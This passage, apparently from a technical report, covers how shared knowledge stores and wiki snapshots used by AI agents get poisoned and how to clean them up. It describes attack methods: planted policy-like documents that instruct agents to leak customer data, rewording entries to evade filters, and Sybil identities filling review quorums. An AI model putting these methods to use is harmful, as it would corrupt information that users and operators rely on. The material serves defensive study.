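Each agent didn't have to review more as the communities grew. Between 24 and 90 agents, reviews per agent stayed level for Sonnet and fell for the other two models, while confirmed entries rose from 7–12 to 45–64. Communities of 12 were too small for the dispute process, which required 20 acceptances from agents that hadn't yet judged the entry.

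### Can reviewers recognise a false fact?

The 12 hostile entries contained instructions, which are easier to spot than plain falsehoods. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested plain falsehoods by taking true statements from a public fact-checking collection and changing a number or a name in some of them. Three small language models then judged each statement without looking anything up, and the majority decided.

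The majority accepted 42.7% of the statements with a wrong number and only 58.1% of the true ones. When the false statements had swapped names instead, it accepted 11.9% of them and 63.9% of the true ones. A panel of three larger models also accepted 44 of 190 false scientific claims.

If PerMIT's reviewers were as good as that majority at spotting wrong numbers, and their errors were independent, the panel would promote a poisoned entry at most about 2% of the time. But it would also remove a disputed true entry 78% of the time if its one hostile member voted against it, so the store would stay fairly clean mainly because few entries could get into it.

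When given a trusted reference text, the same small models rejected every false statement and accepted every true one in the set of altered statements. A poor search tool worked less well on the scientific claims. It cut the share of false claims accepted from 21% to about 2%, but also cut the share of true claims accepted from 60% to about 30%.

This suggests that the gate should show a reviewer independent evidence next to the entry. The entry's source page isn't enough, since a false entry will usually match the hostile page it came from.

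### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Zhou and Lin also found that the models tended to accept the same false statements. All three accepted 15.9% of those with wrong numbers, about three times as many as independent errors would produce. For swapped names, the figure was 3.1%, or 18 times as many. (Both figures leave out statements that a stronger model also failed to recognise as false.)

Using models from different companies helps less than expected. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, so newer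 models may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

A rough calculation shows what this could do to PerMIT's gate term. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 between two models' errors. With $\rho=0.39$ in the earlier formula for judges who share mistakes, the chance that seven reviewers all miss the same poison is

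$$0.39\times0.4+0.61\times0.4^{7}\approx0.16$$

That is about a hundred times the 0.0016 calculated earlier. Real errors may overlap less, and Kohli's task wasn't fact-checking, so the 16% is an illustration rather than a forecast.

The ceiling remains mathematically correct, but it applies only when each honest reviewer has at least a 60% chance of catching the poison even after all the earlier ones have missed it. An average detection rate of 60% is not enough. In the example with overlapping errors, the seventh reviewer's chance is only about 1%. An operator who measures how often single reviewers catch planted errors and puts the average into the formula will therefore get a ceiling that is far too low.

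Each live community used a single model family for every role, including writing and reviewing, which makes shared mistakes especially likely. Jiang and colleagues recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users. They leave open what would happen if an attacker searched for wording that deceives the live reviewers.

### How many identities an attacker has

At a 60% detection rate, each extra identity multiplies the gate term by 2.5. With ten identities, the attacker can fill the whole quorum without deceiving anyone. Identities that qualify for the panel help the attacker even more. If all three identities in the worked example qualified, the panel term would rise from 0.83% to 2.2%.

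PerMIT relies on someone outside the protocol to limit how many identities an attacker can control, as any defence against Sybil attacks must. The limit has to cover every identity the attacker will ever control, because an endorsement can still count long after the attacker has abandoned the account that gave it. PerMIT also groups identities, for instance by organisation. In the tested settings, no more than five of the ten endorsements could come from one group. A company can go further and give all of one employee's agents a single vote, just as they would share a reputation.

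Attackers can also get more chances by rewording an entry. Endorsements and rejections apply to an exact text, so "Returns: 90 days" and "Customers have 90 days to return goods" are separate entries with separate histories. The ceiling of 0.896% covers only one attempt with one text, and the ceilings for 100 reworded versions add up to almost 90%, which is too high to offer much assurance. PerMIT therefore limits how many entries each identity can submit in a given period.

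Exact matching also leaves old endorsements in place when the facts change. If the shop shortens its return period to 14 days, the entry listing 30 days keeps its ten endorsements. Someone has to notice the error and reject the entry, but a promoted entry no longer passes through the gate that would have shown it to them. Jiang and colleagues suggest asking people who have never judged an entry to check it again. If a panel then removes it, users who confirmed it personally keep their own approved copies.

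### Compared with patrolling a wiki

Most approval on a wiki goes unrecorded. A patroller who reads an edit and finds nothing wrong usually moves on, and the page's revision history looks the same as if nobody had read it. Wikis with flagged revisions do record approval, but one reviewer is enough, and ordinary edits require no minimum number of approvals.

WikiTrust tried to infer approval from this silence by raising a word's trust whenever an editor left it unchanged. Such inferences can be unreliable. Many file-sharing programs treated sharing a file as a recommendation, but Walsh and Sirer examined 1,754 cases from Credence in which a user had both shared a file and voted on it, and in about a third of them the user had voted against the file. People often keep sharing a bad file because they haven't got round to deleting it. An agent that retrieves an entry and carries on with its task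 gives even weaker evidence of approval.

PerMIT avoids that guesswork by logging decisions, so an operator can see how many people have judged an entry, which exact text they saw and for what purpose. PerMIT also gives objections more weight than approvals, much as a wiki does by letting one editor undo what many others have left alone. But a mistaken rejection in PerMIT can take 20 people to overrule, whereas a mistaken revert on a wiki takes seconds to undo.

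The wiki's method works better for entries that few people need, because one watcher who knows the subject can correct an obscure page, while a quorum of ten may take years to form there. PerMIT prompts each user to confirm such entries personally. Whoever happens to need the dose of a rarely used drug must then decide whether to accept the entry, which is another reason to check it before publication.

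## Removing poison from the store and its copies

A wiki keeps every version of a page, so an editor can remove a false entry by restoring the earlier text exactly, and can undo the revert with another click if it was a mistake. Suppose somebody falsely changes the return period on a shop's returns page from 30 days to 90, and a colleague later adds a new postal address. The editor should undo only the false change, because restoring the old version would also delete the address.

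However, a revert changes only the page. Text that other software has already copied from the page stays as it was.

| Copy | Why the error stays | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | It holds passages from the last time it was built | Deleting the passages and indexing the page again |
| Cache | It reuses saved answers until they expire | Clearing every answer based on the bad version |
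| Summary or generated page | It has new wording and a different author | Writing it again from corrected sources |
| Private agent memory | The wiki's editors can't see it | A notice to whoever runs the agent |
| Dataset snapshot | It is a fixed file that others have downloaded | A corrected release, if people switch to it |
| Trained model | No single stored sentence corresponds to the error | Retraining on corrected data |

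*資料投毒與知識庫污染* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language post on data poisoning, demonstrates the problem with an unreviewed edit that changed a refund period from the approved 30 days to 180. Eric revoked the edit but didn't rebuild the collection of text that the model searched. All five test queries still retrieved the 180-day version, and none did after a rebuild. Eric had designed the software to search only that collection, so the result was certain in advance and doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But the causes Eric lists are ordinary, such as a failed rebuild, a blocked queue or a cache that takes too long to expire. In each case, the administrator's screen would show the edit as revoked while agents kept reading it.

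### When machines repeated vandalism

In May 2018, Google's information panel on the California Republican Party listed "Nazism" among the party's ideologies. Engadget's *Google search showed ‘Nazism’ as a California Republican Party ideology* (2018) quotes Google as blaming vandalism of public sources such as Wikipedia. That July, Apple's assistant Siri gave a date of death for the comics writer Stan Lee, who was alive. Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* (2018) traced the error to an edit on Wikidata. In August, apps that used Mapbox's maps labeled New York City with an antisemitic name that a vandal had entered in OpenStreetMap, a map that anyone can edit.

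In the most recent well-documented case, on August 12, 2026, Google's panel on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, listed that day as his date of death. A vandal had rewritten his Wikipedia biography to say he had been assassinated.

| Machine reader | How long the source was wrong | How long the copy was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Google on the California Republican Party | A week or less than a minute (reports differ) | Until Google removed it on May 31; start unknown |
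| Siri on Stan Lee | Apparently less than a day | At least until the morning after the first report |
| Mapbox on New York | Briefly, on August 10 | Four hours on August 30, longer on some devices |
| Google on Sam Altman | 42 minutes | Until later that day; exact time not public |

The Mapbox case has the longest delay and the clearest explanation. According to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018), OpenStreetMap's volunteers quickly reverted the edit and blocked the user, but the edit had already entered Mapbox's review process. Mapbox's checks flagged it on August 16, and a human reviewer then approved it by mistake. It reached the public map two weeks later. Mapbox (2018) fixed the map 57 minutes after a customer reported the problem, but warned that the vandalized name might last longer on devices that had saved a copy. By then, OpenStreetMap had been correct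 for 20 days. If Mapbox had checked the edit against the live source just before publishing it, it would have seen that the name was gone.

The times in the Altman case come from tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died*. The false text was on Wikipedia from 09:47 to 10:29 UTC. Somebody posted a screenshot of Google's panel at 12:36, two hours after the revert, though they may have taken it earlier. Three minutes later, another account put the death date back on Wikipedia, and volunteers removed it within minutes. *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* (Kolbe, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports that several temporary accounts added the date before Wikipedia restricted editing of the page. Each new attempt gave Google's software another chance to copy the error.

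The panel also gave a date of death while still describing Altman as OpenAI's current chief executive. Onyx Digital's *The correction runs on a different clock* (2026), a personal blog post, suggests that software should prevent the two from appearing together. It also suggests that services like Google publish how long they take to correct errors copied from elsewhere. Anyone can already work this out for Wikipedia from its revision history.

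The reports on the California case disagree about what Google copied. *Wikipedia Blamed For Google Linking California GOP To Nazism*, an Associated Press story carried by CBS News, describes two edits, one that lasted a week and another, on May 31, that lasted a minute. Poynter (2018) mentions only a brief edit on May 31 and suggests that Google happened to read the page at the wrong moment. Wikimedia said the vandalism was not visible in the text of the article. If so, people looking at the page had little chance of reporting what Google's software read.

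Google told Poynter that more than 99.9% of the Wikipedia edits that appear in its panels aren't vandalism. That may well be true, but it allows up to one bad edit in a thousand and doesn't measure how long each one stays there.

Reading the live page avoids the delay but offers no protection while the page is wrong. In 2018, vandals repeatedly replaced the photograph on Donald Trump's Wikipedia page with an obscene image. iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia* quotes a Wikipedia administrator who believed Siri was reading the page in real time, so its answer switched back and forth with the page for about two hours. Apple temporarily made Siri show web results instead. Operators could likewise send agents to a different source while a page is changing unusually fast.

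These systems mostly displayed facts taken from structured data, and none was an agent based on a language model. Onyx Digital found no evidence that a language model had repeated the false report of Altman's death after Wikipedia corrected it. But an agent that searches a copied index faces the same delay.

### Short-lived edits in permanent snapshots

Developers usually train language models on snapshots of Wikipedia, which are complete copies that Wikimedia publishes on a regular schedule. If a page contains a false edit when Wikimedia copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot even if an editor reverts it a minute later.

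For an edit made at a random time, this isn't as bad as it sounds. Suppose a system copies a wiki every $P$ hours, and a false edit lasts $d$ hours, with $d$ shorter than $P$. The chance that the copy includes the edit is $d/P$, and a bad copy stays in use for $P$ hours, so the average time for which the system has the error is

$$\frac{d}{P}\times P=d$$

This is the same as for a system that reads the live page. But if the copy is made while the edit is on the page, the error lasts the full $P$ hours. An edit that was on the page for 42 minutes would then stay in a daily copy for 24 hours, 34 times as long. In a copy that nobody replaces, such as the 2018 Wikipedia copy used in *PoisonedRAG*, it would stay indefinitely.

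*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) estimates how often an attacker could get a false edit into a Wikipedia snapshot before editors revert it. The researchers made no edits themselves. They based their estimates on how predictable the copying was and how quickly editors had reverted changes over 18 months. They concluded that an attacker could get false edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. In other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers consider their assumptions cautious, but they also expect that limits on editing and blocks on network addresses would keep a real attacker from reaching these levels. The estimates leave out false edits that nobody notices and reverts, which enter every later snapshot regardless of when they were made.

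Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikimedia copy pages in random order over a longer period, so that nobody can predict when a given page will be copied. They calculated that, with an average revert time of 2.5 hours and copying spread over 24 hours, this would protect 89.5% of articles from a single malicious edit. An attacker who keeps restoring the text from new accounts, as happened on Altman's page, would be more likely to succeed.

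The other remedy is to make the copy, wait, and apply any reverts by trusted editors before releasing it. When English Wikipedia editors reverted an edit, they did so within five minutes about half the time and within a day 90% of the time. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore leave about a fifth as many of these edits in the copy. Only reverts by trusted editors are applied because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove true statements. Neither remedy helps much with pages that get little attention or errors that look right.

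Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper came out, but there seems to be no public record of a change to the snapshots since. The paper had more effect on image datasets. These are often just lists of web addresses, so whoever takes over an address can replace the image. Several maintainers now publish a fingerprint of each original image, and a popular download tool can reject images that don't match. But this check also rejects images that changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints, and most of the others had probably changed harmlessly.

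A fingerprint shows that a copy of a knowledge base hasn't changed since somebody made it, but not that the pages were correct at that moment. A snapshot therefore also needs to record the version of each page it contains. If an editor later reverts version 8 of the returns page, the operator can look up which snapshots include that version.

Errors are hardest to remove after a model has been trained on them. In a test on an image model, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images out of about 400 million, and the trained model mislabelled the picture they had chosen 60% of the time. Nobody can delete those images from the trained model. If a language model has learned a false fact, its operator can put the correct one in its context, but a model that checks retrieved text against its training may reject the correction.

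### Retraining a model that isn't broken

An operator who doesn't realise that an error came from the store may try to repair the model instead. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) opens with a hypothetical company whose agents put customer numbers in reports to the board, against company policy. The company retrains the model and the problem goes away, but it returns with the next reporting cycle. The cause is a document in the shared store, written to look like a compliance policy, with instructions to include the numbers.

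The researchers built a system of this kind with three agents, which looked up policies, summarised them and wrote the report. They added planted documents about financial or health records to a store of 90 ordinary ones. They then took 64 planted documents that had caused confirmed violations and ran an existing tool for tracing agents' failures on the records of those violations. One of the tool's three methods attributed all 64 cases to the model. A second attributed half to the model and half to the memory, and the third gave an ambiguous result every time. The abstract mentions only the first of these results.

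Ahad and colleagues also argue mathematically that records of a model's behaviour can't show whether the store is poisoned or the model is badly trained, because either could produce the same records. That holds for an investigator who never changes the store. In practice, the agent's written reasoning may be an easier clue. With the main test model, it cited the planted document as its authority for 59 of 65 documents, so a person who read it would have known which document to check.

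Counterfactual Composition Testing changes the store to find the entry that causes a violation. It first runs the task several times to confirm that the violation recurs. It then removes one entry at a time, starting with those that agents retrieve most often, and runs the task again. If the violation continues, it puts the entry back and tries the next one. It treats the first entry whose removal stops the violation as the cause.

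The researchers tested the method on 25 attacks and 14 harmless cases, using eight planted documents and three models. One attack no longer caused a violation when they repeated it. Of the other 24, the method found the responsible entry in 21, or 87.5%. In the three failures, one model kept writing patient identifiers after the planted document was gone, apparently because it was following the pattern of earlier reports in the store. The method flagged no entry in the 14 harmless cases, but with so few cases, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence).

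Testing every entry in a store of 91 could take 276 runs, at three runs per test. If a log shows that the agents retrieved only nine entries for the task, 30 runs are enough. The runs should use a copy of the system with no access to real email or payments, or the investigation could repeat the damage.

Removing one entry at a time also fails if two entries cause the same error, which is likely when agents save what they read. If the shop's store has the false return period in both the original page and an agent's note, the answer stays at 90 days whichever one the operator removes. The operator can instead remove all the suspects and add them back one at a time, which would expose both entries. But this test misses entries that mislead an agent only in combination, so it's worth trying both tests.

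Ahad and colleagues also tested an information-flow control to prevent such attacks. It marks each uploaded document as external and stores the mark with it. When an agent retrieves the document, software removes any instructions about which data fields to include. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks (97%). An earlier system kept its marks only for the length of a session. It lost them in 101 of the 110 cases, and all 101 attacks succeeded.

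The 97% figure applies to instructions about data fields. "Returns: 90 days" contains no such instruction and would pass through the filter unchanged. Ahad and colleagues add that an attacker could reword the instructions to avoid the filter, and that a summary of an external document is marked as internal. Lasting marks would still help with cleanup, because an operator who finds one hostile upload can quickly list the others from the same source.

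### A removal procedure

Eric's post gives a short checklist for confirming that a revoked document has left the search system. The procedure below extends it to agents' notes, outside readers and actions, and draws on the failures above. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

| Step | Work | Logs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the entry | Trace a wrong answer to the entries behind it and test the suspects | Entries and versions retrieved for each answer; the edit record |
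| List what came from it | Look for notes, summaries and exports that used it | What each agent had read before it wrote; contents of each index and snapshot |
| Invalidate and rebuild | Block the bad versions, restore the good text and rebuild every copy | Version history; time and source versions of each rebuild |
| Notify readers | Tell affected users and the operators of other systems | Who retrieved the entry, who got the answer and who downloaded a copy |
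| Recheck actions | Review what agents did after reading it | Tool calls and answers, linked to the entries in context |

The operator should block a suspect entry from retrieval as soon as there is good reason to doubt it. Blocking is easy to reverse, and without it agents could keep reading poisoned content during the investigation.

Operators still need to confirm what caused an error. After the Altman incident, a news report said that vandals had also added a false death to a second AI executive's Wikipedia page. Onyx Digital read six months of that page's edits and found no false death. If Google's panel was wrong about the second executive, the error came from somewhere else, and reverting edits to the page would not have fixed it.

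Listing the derived entries takes more work. Suppose agents read the false return period 100 times before anyone noticed, and saved three notes during the same task each time. The operator then has 300 notes to check, most of them unrelated to returns. Searching them for "90 days" finds exact copies but misses "about three months", so a language model could pick out likely paraphrases for a person to read. If two of the notes repeat the error, the operator has to look up which agents read those notes, check what they saved, and repeat the process until no new copies turn up. Without a log of what agents had read, the operator would have to search the whole store and might still miss a note containing only "late return accepted, within policy".

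Rebuilding should start with the original page and then move to the copies made from it. If the shop rewrites a summary before correcting the search index, the new summary may pick up the 90-day figure again. Agents should also stop writing to the affected part of the store during the cleanup. Long conversations that contain the error should restart, because an agent that still has the figure in its context can save it again. The operator can keep a list of the removed versions and check it whenever somebody restores a backup.

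To check that the poison is gone, the operator asks a fixed set of questions and looks at which versions of the passages the system retrieves. Checking only the answers can miss a false passage, because a model may correctly answer "30 days" from another passage while the false one is still in its context.

Open wikis mostly don't notify the people who copy their content when a bad edit is removed. Volunteers fixed a bad edit to OpenStreetMap at once, but Mapbox later published it. A company can give everyone who copies its store a feed of removed entries, with the bad version, the period when agents could read it and the correct text. Wikipedia's bot for flagging retracted papers does something similar. The company should sign its notices, since an attacker could otherwise use a false one to make other systems delete a true entry.

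Actions that agents have already taken may matter more than the poisoned text. The shop can search for refunds on purchases older than 30 days and decide whether to let them stand. Letting them stand may be fairest to customers who relied on what the agent told them. If the false figure had been 14 days, agents would have wrongly refused refunds, and a payment log would not show those refusals, so the operator needs records of the agents' answers as well as their tool calls. If agents gave out a wrong drug dose, someone should start contacting patients before the rest of the cleanup is finished.

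### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

Wikis keep old versions of their pages, which investigators can use to see what an attacker wrote. Wrongly accused authors can also use these versions to appeal, and developers can use them to test detectors. But ordinary search should not return old versions to agents, because agents could then still retrieve the error after it has been removed from the current page.

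Some entries should not stay in full even there. A poisoned entry may contain somebody's home address or a false claim about a real person, and the retrieval logs may reveal what customers asked about their health. Onyx Digital notes that EU law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, though the law in some other countries is less settled on how such rights apply to automatically generated panels. Deleting everything at once would satisfy the person concerned but could make it impossible to find the other customers who received the same false answer.

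A workable compromise is to store the bad text separately from the record of where it went. The operator moves the text to an encrypted archive that no agent can read and only a few named people can open, and sets a date for deleting it. The identifiers of entries, versions and tasks can be kept longer, since they are enough to trace copies and reveal much less than the text does. A fingerprint of the deleted text lets software recognise it if it comes back. But anyone who has the fingerprint could work out a short text, such as a phone number, by trying every possibility, so the fingerprint should depend on a secret key.

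How long to keep the identifiers depends on how late errors are discovered. If the shop deletes its logs after 30 days and discovers the false return period after 90, it can trace only the last 30 of those days. Some errors on Wikipedia lasted for years, which is a reason to keep identifiers at least that long for entries where a wrong answer could injure someone. A month is enough for low-stakes entries such as the canteen menu.
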